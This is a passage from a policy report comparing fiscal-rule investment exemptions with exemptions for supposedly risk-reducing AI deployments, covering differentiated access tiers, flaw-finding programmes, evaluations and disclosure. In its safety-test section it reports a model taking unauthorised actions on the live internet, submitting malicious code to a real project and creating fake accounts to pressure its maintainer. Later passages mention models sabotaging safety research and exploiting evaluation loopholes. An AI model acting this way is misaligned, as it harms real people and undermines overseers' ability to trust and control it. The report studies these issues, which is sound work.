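Only one statistical study, by Rolf Strauch in 1998, directly concerns the line between current spending and investment. As von Hagen and Wolff summarise it, constitutional limits on spending in American states shifted expenditure from the current budget, which the limits covered, to the investment budget, which they didn't. This shift is consistent with states relabelling current spending, but also with states cutting services and building more roads, which is what supporters of a golden rule want.

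Research on investment levels has the same weakness. Tkačevs found that recorded investment rose under golden rules, but relabelled wages would also appear as investment unless statisticians corrected the figures. To separate real increases from relabelling, a researcher would need to classify the same items under a fixed definition before and after a government adopted the exemption. New York City's switch to a stricter definition, which added almost $200 million to its declared operating costs, comes close to such a comparison but covers only one city in one year.

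Economists have warned about loose definitions of investment, but their warnings don't show how much relabelling fiscal rules cause. In a survey, Potrafke cites only three early studies of fiscal rules and any kind of creative accounting, and calls for more research.

The false share purchases may be the best available substitute for direct evidence. The EU's deficit limit in effect exempts purchases of financial assets, and a payment to a state company qualifies only if the government expects a market return. Von Hagen and Wolff note that it is very hard for outsiders to check whether governments classify such payments correctly. Governments with opaque budgets seem to have taken advantage of this. An exemption for AI deployments expected to reduce risk would likewise depend on a forecast that the developer has an interest in making favourable.

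### How much of this is the exemption's fault?

Some of the most heated disputes were over small sums. Britain's road correction was worth about £0.4 billion a year, less than a thousandth of public spending, and the statisticians were right to make it. Even the 0.6% of national income estimated for Portugal is small compared with what a European government spends, though it mattered because the deficit limit was only 3%. New York City is a clear exception, since operating costs took up about half of its capital budget.

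Fiscal rules can also work despite evasion. Potrafke concludes that they reduce deficits overall. One of the more convincing studies he describes is of Italy, which relaxed its rules in 2001 for towns with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. Their deficits rose by around 30% over four years compared with those of slightly larger towns.

Removing the exemption for investment wouldn't end evasion either. The EU's 3% limit counts investment in full, but governments looked for other ways around it. American states with strict debt limits borrowed through public authorities that the limits didn't cover, or left the borrowing to local governments. A rule on total debt should be harder to evade than one on the deficit. The model in *Present-biased Government, Creative Accounting and a Pitfall in Balanced Budget Rules* (De Castro-Valderrama, 2021) supports this, but only because its debt rule covers all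 public liabilities.

An exemption may reduce the pressure to cheat, because it lets a government borrow openly for real investment. Suppose the government in the earlier example, which wants to borrow 6, would spend 1 of that on real investment. Exempting it reduces the excess over the limit from 3 to 2, but also gives the government a fourth option, relabelling current spending as investment. If the government finds all four options equally attractive, it uses 0.5 of each. It still disguises 1 in total, but only half of that now appears in the gap between debt and deficits, so a researcher who relied on the gap would wrongly conclude that the exemption had halved the cheating. Total cheating rises if the government finds relabelling more attractive than the other options, and falls if it finds it less attractive.

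## Which AI deployments already get lenient treatment because they reduce risk?

AI developers restrict what their models will do, test models before release and owe reports to some governments. They and lawmakers relax several of these requirements for work that is supposed to protect people. For example, a security company may get a model that writes attack code on request, while the public version of the same model routes the request to a weaker model. No AI developer works under a numerical budget for catastrophic risk, so these permissions are not exemptions from one, and nobody adds up the risk they allow.

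Five kinds of deployment have some claim to be risk-reducing.

| Deployment | How it could lower risk | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing software flaws | Defenders repair flaws before attackers find them | Attackers can use the same skill, or steal a list of unrepaired flaws |
| Biological defence | Researchers develop vaccines and treatments sooner | The same knowledge helps someone make a dangerous pathogen |
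| Monitoring other AI systems | A monitor catches misconduct before it does harm | The monitor may miss misconduct while people drop other precautions |
| AI used for safety research | Researchers learn to control AI sooner | The model may sabotage the work or speed up more dangerous AI |
| A release safer than a rival's | Users leave a more dangerous system | The release may attract new users and make rivals hurry |

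Only the first two clearly get more lenient treatment because of the good they do. Monitors and research assistants also get lighter checks, but because companies mostly run them in-house, where outsiders can't reach the models to misuse them. In their policies, companies give the comparison with rivals as a reason for lowering safeguards.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it. Policy researchers call this differentiated access.

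The safeguards use smaller AI systems to screen what a user asks for. When these systems detect a restricted task, the request goes to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 as the usual substitute for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. When Anthropic launched the first Fable and Mythos pair in June, it estimated that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026) and admitted that some of those requests were harmless.

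Defenders want the looser version because much of their work looks like an attack. A security researcher often confirms that a suspected flaw is real by writing a program that exploits it, and a criminal needs the same program. Anthropic's public models will still look for flaws in a user's own code and patch known ones, but they may block exploit testing and malware analysis.

In October Anthropic divided its permissions for security work into three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals can get only the lowest tier, Defense Access. Red Team Access, named after teams that attack a system with the owner's permission, is for organisations. For the highest tier, Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation, but members of an earlier programme move into it without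 a new review for current models.

A permission covers work on the organisation's own code and systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for customers has to apply again for each service. Its customers may receive a report or repaired code but can't use the model themselves. Anthropic keeps records of use by default to check for abuse, and it can narrow or withdraw a permission. It may turn an applicant down if it can't confirm who they are, or if someone might compel them to share their access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police.

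Anthropic therefore assesses the applicant, the purpose and the security arrangements, but doesn't require evidence that each use lowers risk. Below the highest tier, it decides alone. It has a limited commercial interest in these decisions, because calling a customer a defender lets it sell to someone whose work the public version would block, though not at a higher price. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same price for Mythos as for Fable, $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text).

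OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In May it began a limited preview of a specialised model, described in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). It had already given the previous version to American and British government testers, and it promised safeguards that would "rise with capability". In August it offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 so that they could use its hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that, only days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, because it had reached critical hacking ability in tests.

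Google's arrangements have been less formal. In April 2025 it offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini, to selected organisations for research. That October, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, a system for fixing security flaws in software, and restricted its use to its own researchers. They checked every patch before sending it to the software's maintainers, and had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months.

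### What the search for software flaws has achieved

The fullest public record of protection comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. It gives companies and open-source projects access to Mythos models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes a ledger of its findings. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks software flaws, analyses the ledger as of 2 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the full breakdown.

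| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Counted but not listed publicly | 30,617 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to the software's maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Total | 37,966 |

Excluding duplicates and withdrawals, Anthropic had listed 5,276 flaws and marked about 4% of them as fixed. In the eight weeks before the update, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it, and a list of several thousand unrepaired flaws would be valuable to an attacker. An estimate of how much Glasswing reduces risk would be very different if it were based on the 217 fixes rather than the 37,966 findings.

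The bottleneck is human labour. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had checked about 6,000 by hand. It has since let maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves, and has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who asked for all their results. This moves the checking to maintainers, who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he reviewed, he rejected 19, confirmed six as low in severity, and had not yet decided on nine.

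The figure of 217 still understates the number of repairs. VulnCheck itself found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, and flaws usually enter that catalogue at about the time a fix appears. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that the ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly. After the project's first weeks, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. That suggests a large benefit, but outsiders can't tell how many of those patches fixed serious flaws or how many came from Mythos.

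Not every repair would be additional either, because some duplicates are flaws that other people had also found. VulnCheck expects more of these the longer a finding waits. Glasswing removed no risk where somebody else would have fixed the flaw at the same time, just as Germany's infrastructure fund added no bridge when it paid for one already in the budget. VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. The flaws may have been unimportant, or defenders may have fixed them first, and the count doesn't show which.

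AI can also write the repairs, which would ease the bottleneck if the repairs were sound. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this on six serious, complicated flaws, using OpenAI and Anthropic models under the looser safeguards for verified defenders. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known line of attack and left the program's behaviour otherwise unchanged. Few patches succeeded. Some blocked one line of attack but left another open, and some passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. The researchers concluded that heavily automated repair was more likely to alter a program, hide a flaw or create a new one than to fix the original flaw. Six hard cases are a small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models, but the experiment shows how a deployment meant for defence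 can add flaws.

### Medicine and biological defence

Biology has the same overlap between protection and attack. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, because its tests suggested the model could significantly help an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in August, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, but researchers in those fields can apply for looser safeguards through a separate verification programme.

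According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company gives selected institutions access to a less restricted service after considering their biosafety and security controls.

Both programmes admit beneficial work across the life sciences, not just biological defence, and most of that work has no bearing on catastrophe. Anthropic's own example of useful but sensitive research is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying snake venom. Captopril has helped a great many patients but has not made a pandemic any less likely. If a regulator used these programmes' membership as its list of risk-reducing deployments, it would exempt a large amount of ordinary drug development.

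A scientific job is also weak evidence that a user's purpose is protective. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". There is no public record, comparable to Glasswing's, of the protection the biology programmes have produced, so their benefits are harder to weigh against a case like this one.

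### The safety test that attacked a real project

There is a strong case that testing an AI system for dangerous abilities reduces risk, because developers and governments need the results to decide on safeguards. Testers also need lenient treatment, because they can't measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran such a test, which harmed nobody but easily could have.

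The institute gave models a "capture the flag" exercise, in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and the models ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's first report, which found that in 10 of 122 runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

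In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls this an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default, and it searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

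*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the exercise in simulation to find out why the model had done this. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar faults, though less prominently.

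Anthropic had found four incidents of its own in cybersecurity tests run by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A regulator counting gross risk would have to include such tests, however valuable the results. Most of that risk came from the test setup, and a tester could remove much of it by cutting the internet connection.

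### Monitors and research assistants

After those four incidents, Anthropic used another AI deployment to check for more. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million test transcripts with signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as serious. No team of people could have read that many transcripts, so AI monitoring may be the only practical way to check AI at this scale.

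Such monitors add little direct risk if they can only read and raise an alarm, but people may trust them too much. A monitoring model may miss a fault it shares with the model it checks, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models' invalid justifications for their actions could make monitoring harder. If a company relied on the monitor to justify giving its other models more freedom, a missed warning could do more harm than having no monitor at all.

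AI research assistants have more power, since they write and run code inside the company that builds the models. They might help researchers make AI safer, but a tool that speeds up safety experiments will usually speed up other AI research too. They could also undermine the safety work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested for this by having four models act as coding assistants at an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases of a model sabotaging safety research. This is reassuring, but it covers only those four models, the newest of which dated from late 2025.

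Internal use usually gets a lighter review than a public release. Before using Mythos Preview more widely among its staff, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of whether the model behaved as intended. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use by staff. The review was long enough for some tests but too short to simulate weeks of autonomous work.

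Company policies on internal use of AI are becoming stricter. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its formal safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, but during development only for models at the next level, "Critical". Neither policy treats safety research more leniently, so a team studying how to control AI would face the same rules as a team using the same model to build a more capable one.

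### Clauses about rivals and benefits

Some developers' safety policies also let them relax their safeguards in response to a competitor. OpenAI's framework allows this if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Anthropic might reduce its safeguards if a competitor was already creating the danger, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised in that event to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation.

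Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and applied the argument more broadly. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. By that reasoning, almost any release by a careful company could count as reducing risk.

Whether such a release lowers risk depends on where its users come from. Say a rival's model has 100 million users and adds 5 units of catastrophic risk a year, and a new model would add 4 units for the same number of users. If everyone switches, the total falls from 5 to 4. If the new model instead attracts 100 million people who weren't using the rival's, the total rises to 9. In both cases, the developer could truthfully say that its model is safer than the rival's.

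Meta's February 2025 policy reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that only matched what attackers could already get elsewhere would not reach it. Meta also committed to considering a model's benefits along with its risks when deciding whether to release it. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of certain measures may depend on whether other companies adopt them.

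Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter with vetted users than with rivals. It allowed trusted users a version with reduced safeguards, but only if Anthropic could show that other controls, such as vetting, restricted access and monitoring, gave "equivalent levels of assurance". Anthropic had to replace any safeguard it removed, even when the user's purpose was good.

### Exemptions in law

Lawmakers have mostly exempted AI based on who uses it or at what stage, and seldom because it reduces risk. California's law on frontier AI, enacted in 2025, excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. It also excludes information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", which means comparing what the model provides with what would be available without it. The law doesn't exempt internal use, and large developers have to explain how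 they manage the risk from it. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 exempted accredited universities doing academic research. It also barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the exemption freed universities from a limit on deployment as well as from duties to plan and report. The limit applied to each model separately and set no numerical threshold.

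The European Union's AI Act has broader exclusions. It doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes pre-market research and testing, except testing in real-world conditions. A company that moves a military system to civilian use must comply with the Act. The military exclusion covers both missile-guidance and missile-warning systems, so it doesn't depend on whether a system makes anyone safer.

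The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models lets a provider skip certain outside evaluations if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already been through the full assessment. This allowance is narrower than the companies' clauses about rivals, because the provider must know the reference model well and a competitor's reckless release wouldn't qualify.

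The Act's nearest example of an exemption that depends on protective purpose is in banking. The Act classifies systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy as high-risk, which brings extra duties, but it exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Both kinds of system can use the same customer records and even the same model. A bank whose software did both jobs would have a reason to describe it as fraud detection.

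## Is "risk-reducing" easier or harder to verify than "investment"?

An inspector can check whether a bank's software detects fraud by looking at what the bank does with the results. There is much less evidence for checking whether an AI deployment reduces catastrophic risk, because nobody can examine a catastrophe that didn't happen. Governments have also spent decades building the definitions, records and statistical offices they use to check investment, and little comparable exists for AI.

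| | Investment | Risk-reducing AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed unit | Money | None in use; researchers propose expected harm, and companies mostly use words such as "low" |
| Record of the transaction | Payments, contracts and usually an asset | Logs of use, which the developer holds |
| Standard definition | International rules for national accounts | None |
| Outside classifier | Statistical offices, with auditors checking the accounts | Usually the developer itself |
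| Reversing an error | Statisticians can revise the accounts, and governments can repay debt | A regulator can withdraw permission but can't undo a leak or a catastrophe |

### Units, records and definitions

Investment is measured in money, so an accountant can add a £3 million road to a £5 million hospital wing. But Anthropic rated its main risks in words in its August 2026 risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, the company raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and kept automated AI research at "low". A regulator can't add two "low" ratings together, or use them to work out how much protection would cancel one of the risks.

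The baseline for measuring risk is also unsettled. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* praises Anthropic for estimating both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, given that other developers exist. A model that matches what rivals already offer could have a high absolute risk and almost no marginal risk, so a developer that could choose between the two figures might not need an exemption.

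Investment leaves better records than risk reduction does. When New York City charged wages to its capital budget, its payroll records still showed that the money had gone to wages. An AI developer's logs record what a user asked and what the model produced, but not what the user did next. A request to test an attack program looks the same in the logs whether it comes from a hospital's security team or from someone who has stolen the team's password.

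Under the international rules for national accounts, a fixed asset is a produced asset that its owner will use in production for more than a year. Statisticians widened this definition in 2008 to include research and development and weapons systems, but they did so for every country at once, not to help one finance minister meet a fiscal rule.

AI companies haven't even agreed on how to define the risk they would be reducing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its policy suggests, but outsiders can hold it only to the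 policy.

The nearest thing to a standard document is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) complains that AI researchers use the name but little of the method. Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, whereas AI safety cases tend to rely on tests that found nothing wrong with a finished model. Feakins et al. warn that this could lead to "paper safety", where the document just rubber-stamps a decision.

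A safety case for a risk-reducing deployment would be harder to write than an ordinary one, because the developer would have to show how much risk the system removes elsewhere as well as how much it adds. Testing the system can't establish how much risk it removes, because that depends on attackers, defenders and other companies' models.

### The prevented catastrophe

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year without a deployment and 0.8% with it. The deployment removes a fifth of the risk, which would be a large benefit. But the world either has the deployment or doesn't, so nobody can observe both figures.

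Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens provides very little evidence of whether the deployment works. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, if the deployment does nothing, and 0.992^10, or 92.3%, if it works. Ten safe years are therefore only 1.02 times as likely if it works as if it does nothing. It would take almost 1,500 safe years in a row to raise that ratio to 20, and even at the lower rate a catastrophe would almost certainly happen first.

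Measuring the benefits of a bridge also requires estimating how people would have travelled without it. But a golden rule doesn't require that estimate. The bridge counts as investment because the government acquired it, even if hardly anyone drives across it. A test that does involve a counterfactual can produce conflicting answers. Economists reached quite different estimates of how much of the borrowing for Germany's infrastructure fund paid for additional investment, although they had detailed budgets to work from.

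A developer can still produce indirect evidence by measuring one step on the route to harm. Say criminals attack hospitals 100 times a year and succeed 20% of the time. An AI system finds and repairs flaws in the hospitals' software, and afterwards only 10% of test attacks succeed. Successful attacks should fall from 20 a year to 10. But if the criminals respond by attacking twice as often, the number returns to 20. If they attack town councils instead, the harm moves somewhere the developer isn't measuring. The test result is therefore good evidence about the software but weaker evidence about total harm.

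### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Recent discoveries show how hard it can be to tell whether an activity is protective. Cryptography keeps payments and messages private by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

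The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected. Both companies intend to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

Whether this work lowered risk depends on who would otherwise have found the weaknesses, and when. Suppose it takes four years to replace the old cryptography after a warning. If attackers would have found the weaknesses in year three, a warning today leaves them one year to use what they found. Without the warning they would have had at least four years, since defenders would have started only after noticing the attacks. But if attackers would have needed fifteen years, and everyone would have moved to the new standards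 by then because of quantum computers, the discovery prevented nothing and created a secret that someone could steal.

The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both arguments are reasonable, but they are forecasts about other people's research. The companies are also strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They may be right that the same ability is protective in their own tests and dangerous when most others use it.

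The public can't check much of this because the companies didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The secrecy makes sense, since publishing the methods would help attackers, but an outsider would need some of those details to judge how long a lead the defenders have. Governments are better placed to check. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government briefed, has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to the news site The Record.

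Anthropic was much more open about some earlier findings. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check, because even with a computer-checked proof, an expert may have to confirm that the theorem describes the right problem.

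Anthropic could let everyone check the July findings because publishing them endangered nobody. Defenders have more reason to act on a discovery that affects systems in use, but the developer also has more reason to keep the evidence secret. An exemption that required public proof would therefore favour less important discoveries.

### Safety benchmarks and general ability

Developers also make some safety claims that outsiders can test, because the claims rest on published benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. The title refers to presenting an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which is close to what this report calls relabelling.

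They began with 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and calculated the single weighted score that best captured the differences between models. For the 26 chat models they studied, this score explained about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. They then ranked the models by general ability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

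| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress in supervising AI on hard tasks | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
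| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5%, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table tracked general ability at least as closely as those tests did. A developer could have raised its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model.

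Small changes in a measure could reverse the result. Calibration, for example, means knowing how likely one's own answers are to be right. Among chat models, one common measure of it, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a 20.1% correlation. A developer that wanted to report progress on calibration could choose the Brier score and get most of its improvement from more accurate answers.

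Ren and colleagues also describe something close to actual relabelling. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions that can reveal prejudice and unambiguous ones that mainly check whether a model understands the text. BBQ's creators presented the unambiguous questions as a comparison, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with general ability. Ren and colleagues say that prominent developers, including Google DeepMind, nevertheless reported higher scores on these questions as evidence of safety. The researchers call this a mistake and don't show that anyone intended to mislead.

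A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general ability. A model that repeats fewer medical myths may do less harm, whatever the cause. A technique that makes one model more truthful without making it more capable in other ways is also progress, even if truthfulness and ability usually rise together across models. But the correlation undermines the claim that a higher score came from safety work, since a larger model would probably have scored better anyway.

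The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, so the correlations may differ for current ones. It also doesn't show how often companies mislabel research. Test results have also become harder to interpret since then. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A regulator relying on a safety score would have to ask both whether it measures safety and whether the model behaves the same way outside the test.

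### What METR could see and what it could publish

An outside evaluator with access to private evidence can learn more than benchmarks show. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Such a speedup matters for safety because a developer whose models help build their successors may move faster than anyone can assess the risks.

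Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

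According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2", although Anthropic's wording was consistent with its own best estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

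Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. One calculation, based on an index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Britain's Treasury had similar freedom to choose its assumptions when it dated the economic cycle.

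Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help other developers move faster. That is itself a claim to be reducing risk, but the redactions also protect the company's lead. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check and said the details were also commercially sensitive.

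Anthropic deserves some credit for the arrangement. It gave METR unreleased benchmark scores, training data and interviews with staff, and METR could say where the redactions affected its conclusions. An earlier review for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), which covered the August report's section on misaligned AI, had weaker terms. That team saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

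But METR needed an invitation, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, whereas a statistical office can usually demand a ministry's accounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full evidence. A regulator who had to confirm that a deployment reduces risk would need similar powers to compel disclosure, because the most useful evidence may be what a developer least wants competitors to see.

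### Correcting a mistake

When the ONS found that it had counted road repairs twice, it corrected its figures back to 1998. New York City took years to move its operating costs out of the capital budget, but it could still move them and repay the debt. Such mistakes can be expensive, as the city's crisis showed, but a later government can usually repair the damage.

A regulator that wrongly exempts an AI system can withdraw the exemption, but it can't recall a stolen copy of the system, make an attacker forget a method, or undo the risk people have already faced. It may also be slow to notice the mistake. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's automated screening for chemical and biological misuse that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. When the company disclosed the gap, it also revised its past assessment of that risk for the worse. If the gap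 had affected an exempt deployment, the regulator would have counted the risk as zero throughout.

Most mistakes of this kind will do no visible harm. If each unit of risk is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and a regulator wrongly exempts a deployment that adds 3 units, a year's mistake has a three-in-a-million chance of ending in catastrophe. The regulator will almost always have time to correct the mistake, but nobody has an obvious reason to look for it when nothing has happened.

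### When companies classify themselves

Two existing laws let a company decide for itself whether an AI rule applies, but those provisions don't deal with catastrophic risk. Only the New York law has been in force long enough to have a track record.

New York City began enforcing its law on automated hiring tools in July 2023. Employers must have an independent auditor check whether a tool favours applicants of one sex, race or ethnicity, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that thinks its recruiters' opinions count for more than the tool's score can decide that the law doesn't apply to it,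 without telling anyone.

In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't tell whether the remaining employers used no such tools, judged their tools exempt or broke the law, a situation they called "null compliance". The results therefore don't show either that about 95% of the employers were evading the law or that the law was working.

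New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and a public classifier is little help if its staff don't know what to look for.

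The European Union's AI Act tries to avoid some of this. It treats AI systems as high-risk if they do certain jobs in areas such as hiring, education and policing. Article 6(3) exempts a system in those areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, or prepares material for a person to assess. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies for this exemption.

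The provider decides whether its system meets these conditions. Unlike a New York employer, it has to document its reasoning before selling the system and enter the system in a public EU database, which would at least give national authorities a list of everyone who claimed the exemption. The authorities can ask for the documents, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules.

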